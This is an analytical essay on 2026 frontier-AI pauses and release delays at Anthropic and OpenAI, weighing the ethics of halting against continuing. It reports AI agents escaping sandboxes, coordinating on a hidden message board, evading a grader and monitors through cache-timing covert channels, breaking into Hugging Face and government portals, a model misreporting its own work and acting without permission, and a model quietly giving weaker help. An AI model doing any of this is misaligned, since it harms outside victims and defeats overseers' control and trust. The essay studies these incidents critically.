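In October, Amodei replied on X to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Amodei links to the reply in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as an example of giving up revenue or part of the company's lead for its mission. He also argues that a leading company has more power to raise the industry's standards, so he would count a lost lead as a loss of influence too.

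Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how large the lead was or how much of it the delay used up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi agrees that the choices Amodei listed were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The restriction may also have benefited Anthropic commercially. Marcus, a critic of AI companies, argues in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic used the danger to attract publicity and then sold the model with some guardrails added. He compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. The comparison understates the evidence of danger, since Anthropic could point to particular flaws that maintainers had confirmed and repaired. His point about publicity is stronger, because customers may want a model more when they are told it is too dangerous to buy. That would make the delay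 less of a sacrifice, though the flaws would still have been repaired.

Holding back the model also denied most users its improvements in ordinary programming for four months. After the release, Fable 5's classifiers sent legitimate researchers in biology, chemistry and security to a weaker model. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the biological safeguards are. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

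Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Fable 5 also gave users deliberately less effective help with building advanced AI models, without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in the long technical document accompanying the model. But users who don't know they are getting a weaker answer won't know to look for help elsewhere, and may rely on work they would otherwise have checked.

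A rival can also reduce what a delay achieves. In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting a race. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei thought that Anthropic had probably lost its lead in consumer AI as a result, while the world had probably gained a few months. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By October it was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A delay is still valuable if people use the time to fix software flaws, but Anthropic could not keep such abilities out of reach indefinitely by restricting its own model.

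### Objections to limited access

Limited access still carries risk. An employee of a partner organisation could misuse the model, or a thief could steal a login. The risk grows with the number of partners, even when each of them is careful, and in June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 to the original fifty. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be about 22% for fifty organisations (1 − 0.995^50) and about 63% for two hundred. These figures are only illustrative, and Anthropic did require new partners to meet security conditions first.

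Restricting customer access also does nothing about accidents inside the company. One of Calvin's criticisms, which Zvi reproduces, concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later retreated from that letter.

Another objection is that a private company decided whom to protect first. The launch partners it named were mostly large American technology companies, along with the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic admitted in June that the first group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare, and it included those sectors in the expansion. Starting with companies such as Microsoft and Apple was defensible, because fixing their software protects everyone who uses it, including hospitals. But hospitals may also depend on specialised software that none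 of those companies maintains, and they had no say in how long they would wait.

Zvi asked who would decide when more people could have the model. Anthropic consulted the US government and its partners but kept the decision for itself. It suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but none existed in April, and waiting for one would have delayed the repairs. That excuses Anthropic for making the first decisions itself, but the excuse weakens with each new model if the company has had time to help set one up and still decides alone.

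## OpenAI's training pauses and shelved release in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents got into other organisations' computers during testing and training. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers, but withholding a model from customers would not have prevented these intrusions, because no customer had asked for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

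The agents in OpenAI's July test of cyber capabilities were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the open internet. Perez describes how they set up their own message board, broke out of the sandboxes and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

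Only OpenAI could have stopped the intrusion at its source. A public warning beforehand would have done little for Hugging Face. The company hosts other people's software, so it must expect attacks even without a general warning. A useful warning would have had to include OpenAI's plan to test agents with reduced safeguards in sandboxes they might escape from. But if OpenAI had known the agents might escape, it should have repaired the sandboxes or called off the test.

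At the time, OpenAI's public products also had safeguards that would have prevented the break-in, according to tests the company ran afterwards and reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Removing some safeguards makes sense in a test like this, because testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But the test then needs stronger sandboxes and closer supervision. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

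### The August pauses

OpenAI's first halt came immediately after the break-in, when it stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It checked each kind of work before letting that work resume.

On 7 August OpenAI halted more work, this time because of test results, and announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, its next model. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, already required safeguards during the development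 of a Critical model, even if the company did not plan to release it.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, models learn by attempting tasks. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense, so it had probably ended before the announcement. The company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

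The new safeguards included automated detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. The detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep going for an hour after the detectors flagged it, even if these targets were met.

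### Astra's release and another escape

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release, which began two days later. One test used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation that the agents had been working on in July, and added tempting security systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, attacked them in 56% of runs when tested without its usual safeguards, while Astra never attacked them. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one in twelve requests got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI had other filters that might catch them.

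OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This partial halt probably cost the company some sales, which gives it a reason to relax the limit early.

On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. The pause did not extend to releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 29 September 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company had reason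 to treat them more strictly than finished ones.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. They also passed messages between tasks that were meant to be isolated by changing what was in a processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

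The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly low standard for agents that had just found previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI cut its training systems off from the live internet and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead. It would restore access only when better safeguards justified it, although Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

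### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to the interview, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the training pause, and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base.

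OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. If OpenAI would otherwise have met its October release date, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

Altman called the decision "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how the company would handle a dangerous model that customers liked.

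Jain said OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe too, but that it applied an extremely high standard when it made models available to users, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. A lower standard inside the company is hard to defend after July, when agents that were unavailable to the public attacked Hugging Face.

### Files on an Australian government portal

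In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Veja lists an Australian health statistics portal among the sites that OpenAI's agents wrongly accessed, along with sites run by US federal agencies.

OpenAI might have protected other organisations by shutting down every agent it had on the day it found out, but the Australian government would still have needed to know about the files. Someone had to close the gap, find out whether the agent had copied anything, and contact anyone whose information was exposed. Like the golfer whose ball is already in the air, OpenAI could no longer prevent the intrusion, so it owed the people affected a prompt warning.

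OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. It may have needed some of that time to confirm what the agent had done. But it could have sent a short first notice before it finished investigating, so that the Australians could start checking their own records.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible, according to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary in Chinese. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most could not have defended themselves against a test they knew nothing about, but once told, they could look for damage.

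### Whether the pauses came in time

The table sets out what prompted each halt and what it left running.

| Halt | What prompted it | What could continue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | An attack by OpenAI's agents | Research runs without code execution or internet tools | OpenAI cleared other work case by case |
| 7 August | Astra's test results | Astra work that met stricter security rules | Other work waited for more secure systems |
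| Announced 18 August | The break-in and Astra's test results | Training other than reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs after two weeks, the largest on 28 August |
| 20 September | A research model's escape | Releases of finished models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | Plans for more training from the same base model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

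Halting a system after an attack can protect others, but it doesn't fulfil the developer's duty to the first victim. Whether OpenAI failed Hugging Face therefore depends on what it could have foreseen and done before July. It could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. But it had set capable models to work on attacking software, reduced their safeguards and left gaps in its monitoring, so it should have expected that some might attack the wrong target. Monitoring them more closely would have been a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the research.

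By September the danger was no longer surprising. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a research model, which may or may not have come from that run, reached the internet. In August the company was already investing in automated tests in which its models would attack its own defences. When it ran such an exercise after the September escape, the agents found several ways out, and OpenAI repaired them and resumed training within eleven days. If it had spent another eleven days on this before restarting the large run, the run would have resumed on 8 September. That short delay would have been worthwhile for a better chance of catching the configuration error, though the tests might still have missed it.

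The September escape seems to have done little damage, and the wider pause that followed was a stronger response than the incident alone required. The pause made sense because the same weakness could have let an agent escape and do something worse. The halts of 7 August and 28 September fit the duty to prevent harm even better, since in both cases OpenAI acted on test results before the model had hurt anyone.

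### Who decided that work could resume

OpenAI made the decision itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is less definite about the first step, saying only that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient.

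METR and Redwood Research had also examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations said they had not verified this. Most existing rules would not have specified what OpenAI had to prove, either. Perez examined forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found none with a complete account of when a halted system may run again.

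OpenAI proposed its own standard three days before it resumed training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are under control, like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

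The training team would have to explain how it had trained the model to behave and how it would contain and monitor it. Bu reports that someone from another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, to which the training team would have to reply. Staff would also check whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. Astra's perfect record with the tempting security systems, for example, would be less reassuring if Astra had recognised them as a trap.

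Senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. Suppose three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If any one of them could stop the run, the chance of stopping it would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If at least two had to agree, it would be about 65%. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws. The veto would therefore help less than in this calculation.

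Under the guidelines, training should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If staff discover a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they should start the procedure for pausing every run that relies on that case. This would improve on the pauses after July and September, because a run could stop when the argument for its safety failed, before an agent escaped. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they are not evidence that the October restart met this standard.

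### The competitive cost

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

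OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity may be a useful guide to general ability, but it is little help in predicting how a model will behave. If OpenAI measured the base model, GPT-6.1 Astra would get the same score as a more honest model trained from the same base. Altman and Brockman's first limit would therefore need another criterion, and they proposed that it also depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

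They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Without a first limit, nobody can tell when the commitment would require OpenAI to stop.

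In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) joked that it was a pity nobody could do anything about the speed of AI progress. The joke is a little unfair to Altman, whose company had paused its training two months earlier, but it is fairer as a response to the essay, which also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

OpenAI did not put a figure on the cost of the pause, but in August it said that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of computers, it could do about 17% less of that work. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the pause had evidently not ruined the company. Shared rules could reduce the cost by making rivals bear it too. Anthropic announced a delay of its own on the same day as the essay. *Anthropic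 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive described the delay as proactive rather than a response to an incident.

Rivals' behaviour matters less for accidents of this kind than for the spread of dangerous abilities. If OpenAI withholds a model that can attack hospitals, criminals may use a competitor's instead. But if it stops a badly contained test, its agents can't attack anyone through that test, whatever its competitors do. A rival might still have its own accident, especially if it raced ahead with weaker safeguards. That risk is a good reason for OpenAI to seek common rules, but OpenAI could not have used it as an excuse to Hugging Face.

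## Anthropic: warning about AI while continuing to build it

OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because one of its models had reached the internet. Anthropic delayed its next model that autumn, although it said that nothing had gone wrong. Its leaders had spent much of the year warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, but had kept building it apart from partial halts like this one. They argue that the world would be in more danger if Anthropic stopped.

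### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to have in place as its models become more capable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

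Whether Anthropic had to pause under its old pledge depended on its own safeguards, but under the new policy it also depends on its rivals' progress. There is some logic in this, since a halt prevents less harm if a rival is about to build the same thing. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic at least changed the policy openly, so people could stop relying on a promise it might not keep. Employees who had joined because of the pledge could still feel cheated.

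### The warnings of June and September

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which its co-founder Jack Clark helped write. It discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic already does a limited version of this. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

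METR later gave the warning some outside support. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October and reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. The software developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of Anthropic, accepts that this was an outside measurement but points out that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

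On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, common standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

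The warning soon led Altman to promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the warning. The release broke no promise, because Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down. But if the danger could arrive within months, a company that could slow down on its own needed a good reason not to do so.

### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

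Amodei announced in a November essay that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he explained that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Security matters before training starts because Anthropic cannot switch off a stolen copy of a model.

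Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gaps are that small, Anthropic would seldom have a large lead, so its February policy might seldom require a pause. The delay seems to have gone beyond the policy.

The essay also introduced a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and it gives people time to study the new model.

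If a company finished a frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers on the old model for about 16% of that time. If new models arrived every 30 days, the share would be 47%, so the limit becomes stricter as development speeds up. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the 90-day pace, that would keep each new model out of capability research for at least two-thirds of the time until the next one was ready.

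Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives median estimates of how much each waiting period would delay two milestones. He assumes that developers stick to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and he describes the uncertainty as high.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
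|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. But the company said it wanted the time for security and alignment work, which could prevent more harm than the few days' postponement if it succeeds. If that work achieves little, the delay will prevent little harm.

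Anthropic also delayed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. All these limits are partial halts, because the company still sells its existing models and continues most of its research.

### Amodei's case for continuing

Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He trained as a biologist and started working on AI partly because he thought it could speed up the search for treatments for major diseases.

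His case for Anthropic begins with the claim that developers can reduce the risk from AI. Criminals can do less with a model that has strong safeguards. People are less likely to lose control of a model if its developer trains it carefully, can see what is happening inside it, and will hold it back when something looks wrong. Since several companies can build powerful AI, a careful one can at least make its own models safer. Those models may also help defend people against AI that others have built carelessly.

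Amodei also expects rivals to copy good practice, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Its reputation also attracts staff. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

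Amodei concedes that Anthropic's lead, which gives it more influence over its rivals, also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly but well enough to reduce the overall risk.

The agreement to admit evaluators is a good recent example of rivals copying Anthropic. Zvi praised the commitment in his response to the November essay, but he says the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to help them get a job at Anthropic.

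Zvi's larger objection is that Anthropic's rivals copy its ambition as well as its precautions, so its race to build superintelligence encourages them to race too. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, so spreading them does little to make up for a faster race. And since Amodei accepts that a company can influence others without leading, Zvi doubts that Anthropic needs to lead.

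Combining these arguments raises another difficulty. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, some might also copy a halt. But if they copy only the practices that are easy to adopt, the Race to the Top will not spread the demanding precautions that the worst dangers may require. Amodei could fairly reply that some practices fall between the easy ones and a halt, and that Anthropic can persuade rivals to adopt those.

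The argument about authoritarian states is a reason against all American companies stopping together. In September Amodei warned that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). But if Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week halt by every American company would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that long, so the argument doesn't rule out short halts, even across the industry.

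### George the chemist

Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". According to TheWrap, he said they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risk.

The philosopher Bernard Williams examined similar reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), using the example of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the colleague says, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

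If only the results matter, George should accept the job, because his family will have an income and the weapons research will go more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that was right. He held that we are each specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and he objected to a theory that would make George set aside his deepest commitments because of another chemist's plans.

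Amodei does not oppose AI the way George opposes the weapons, so he can build it without betraying his convictions. But George's excuse is weaker for Amodei in one respect, because George makes the weapons less dangerous by working without enthusiasm, while Anthropic has to work fast to stay at the frontier.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover gave more weight to results. He discussed a principle drawn from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's statement that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover asked whether people who refuse to take part in something harmful, even when refusing helps nobody, are too concerned with their own virtue. A developer that halted just to feel innocent, while a more reckless rival took over its work, would be open to that criticism.

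Glover also imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has robbed someone. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. It would be absurd to conclude that no bandit had done anything wrong.

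If five AI companies each make a dangerous race slightly faster, none of them can excuse itself by pointing out that its own contribution is small. A company might instead argue that if it stopped, another would cause the same harm in its place. But all five could make this argument at once, and all might continue because each correctly predicts that the other four will.

That is a good reason to seek an agreement, as Amodei does, and for each company to say exactly what its rivals would have to do before it halted. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse. An offer to halt alongside the two or three closest rivals would be easier to test.

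### How replacement changes the calculation

In the earlier example, halting removed 90 of 100 units of expected harm and a warning removed 20. Suppose a rival recreates the hazard with probability *r*, and its system is just as dangerous. Halting alone then removes 90(1 − *r*) units, which equals the warning's 20 when *r* is 7/9, or about 0.78.

The developer can still both warn and halt. If it has already warned people, and the warning protects them equally well from the rival's system, halting removes a further 72(1 − *r*) units.

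| Probability of replacement, *r* | Removed by halting alone | Removed by halting after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 36 |
| 0.78 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that was 90% sure another would take its place if it halted could truthfully say that a warning would achieve more than a halt. But this would justify warning without halting only if the halt itself caused more than 7.2 units of harm. Even if replacement were certain, the halt would achieve nothing, but replacement would not make it harmful.

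Amodei can show that halting would be harmful only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, as he claims. If the rival's system had an expected harm of 130 units, halting would leave 10(1 − *r*) + 130*r* units, which exceeds the original 100 once *r*, the probability of replacement, is above 0.75. On these figures, Anthropic would have to be much safer than its replacement and quite likely to be replaced.

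A rival would not necessarily replace what Anthropic does. George's laboratory has one vacancy, whereas several companies are already building frontier models. If Anthropic halted, they might gain its customers and hire its staff, but they would mostly carry on as before, and Anthropic's accidents would stop.

Anthropic has had such accidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of its models got into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. While attempting an impossible task, one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator rights on another organisation's system, and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic later suspended some of these tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Calling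 off the test beforehand would not have caused a rival to commit the same intrusion.

Replacement matters more if the main danger comes from whichever company first builds superintelligence. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that AI has roughly an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. He argues that, on those figures, stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic.

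But Anthropic could stay in the race and lose. If it had a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its participation would raise the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its participation also made everyone hurry, and the hurry lowered that chance by more than seven percentage points whoever won, the world would be better off if Anthropic stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to choose favourable ones.

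### What the calculation omits

After a halt, a rival may take months to catch up, and people can use that time to protect themselves, as software companies did while Anthropic withheld Mythos. If the extra time reduced the expected harm of the rival's system from 100 units to 85, the halt would prevent 15 units of expected harm even if the rival were certain to replace the halted system. A halt may also set an example that makes replacement less likely.

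One argument against stopping is that Anthropic would lose influence. A company without a frontier model has less revenue for safety research and fewer practices for its rivals to copy, and governments may pay less attention to its warnings. Amodei gives this argument great weight, although former AI researchers and outside experts can also influence policy.

The figures also leave out Anthropic's own duty not to impose a serious risk on others. A factory may not poison a river today on the grounds that another factory would poison it tomorrow. The people downstream can object to what each factory does to them, even if they would have fallen ill anyway. As a hazard creator, Anthropic cannot justify the risk it imposes merely by predicting correctly what its rivals would do.

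This duty may have limits. If Anthropic could show that continuing to build AI would save a great many people whom a rival would otherwise kill, most people would count that heavily in its favour. But the company would need strong evidence, and the people at risk should be able to examine it.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland agrees that the United States should not simply let China win, but he first wants companies to pause, as soon as possible, research that makes AI more capable. The pause would gain time and convince China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

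He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so slowing down only in the United States can't provide enough time. Amodei appears more confident that the right choices by American companies and lawmakers can make the risk very small. They disagree about pausing largely because they disagree about how hard the technical problem is.

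The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did. Lifland's plan allows for that by treating the pause as a first step in talks with China. The pause would still use up part of the US lead, and China might prolong the talks to catch up. A time limit would reduce that danger, but China would then know how long it had to wait.

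Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would, he objects only to pausing unilaterally. If he would not, he must think that AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely justify continuing even with no race to win. The essay does not distinguish these positions, and a government willing to negotiate would need to know which one he holds.

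### "We would stop"

Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than the February policy, which makes an exception for a company without a lead. It also fits his argument, because being more careful than its rivals would be a much weaker reason for a developer to continue if even a careful developer could not make AI safe.

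The promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Zvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects he would notice if it couldn't. Noticing might be especially hard for people with so much at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, Zvi concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Amodei wants to keep people involved in the process, and he says it would be dangerous for any company to try to automate it fully.

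Believing that something is possible is also different from being on course to do it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone can believe that a problem is solvable even though it has no solution today, so Anthropic could fall well short of safety without triggering Amodei's condition.

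The promise would be worth more if Anthropic named the evidence that would lead it to stop. For example, it might commit to stopping if its best models repeatedly deceived its monitors and it could not fix the problem within a set time. Outside evaluators could then judge whether that had happened. Anthropic would find even a rough test harder to explain away later than a statement of belief.

Anthropic could afford to halt for some time. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it could keep selling its existing models without training new ones. But Zvi estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and many of those commitments can't be cancelled. The longer a halt lasted, the more likely it would be to ruin the company, and each new commitment makes it harder for the leaders to keep their promise.

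### Whether the delay was real

Tech Trenches calls the delay a pause that nobody can see. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, they won't see when pre-training begins, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the announcement would present an ordinary gap in the schedule as a sacrifice.

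The prospectus gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and stated in it that the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a frontier model for more than a month. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, and another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake delay.

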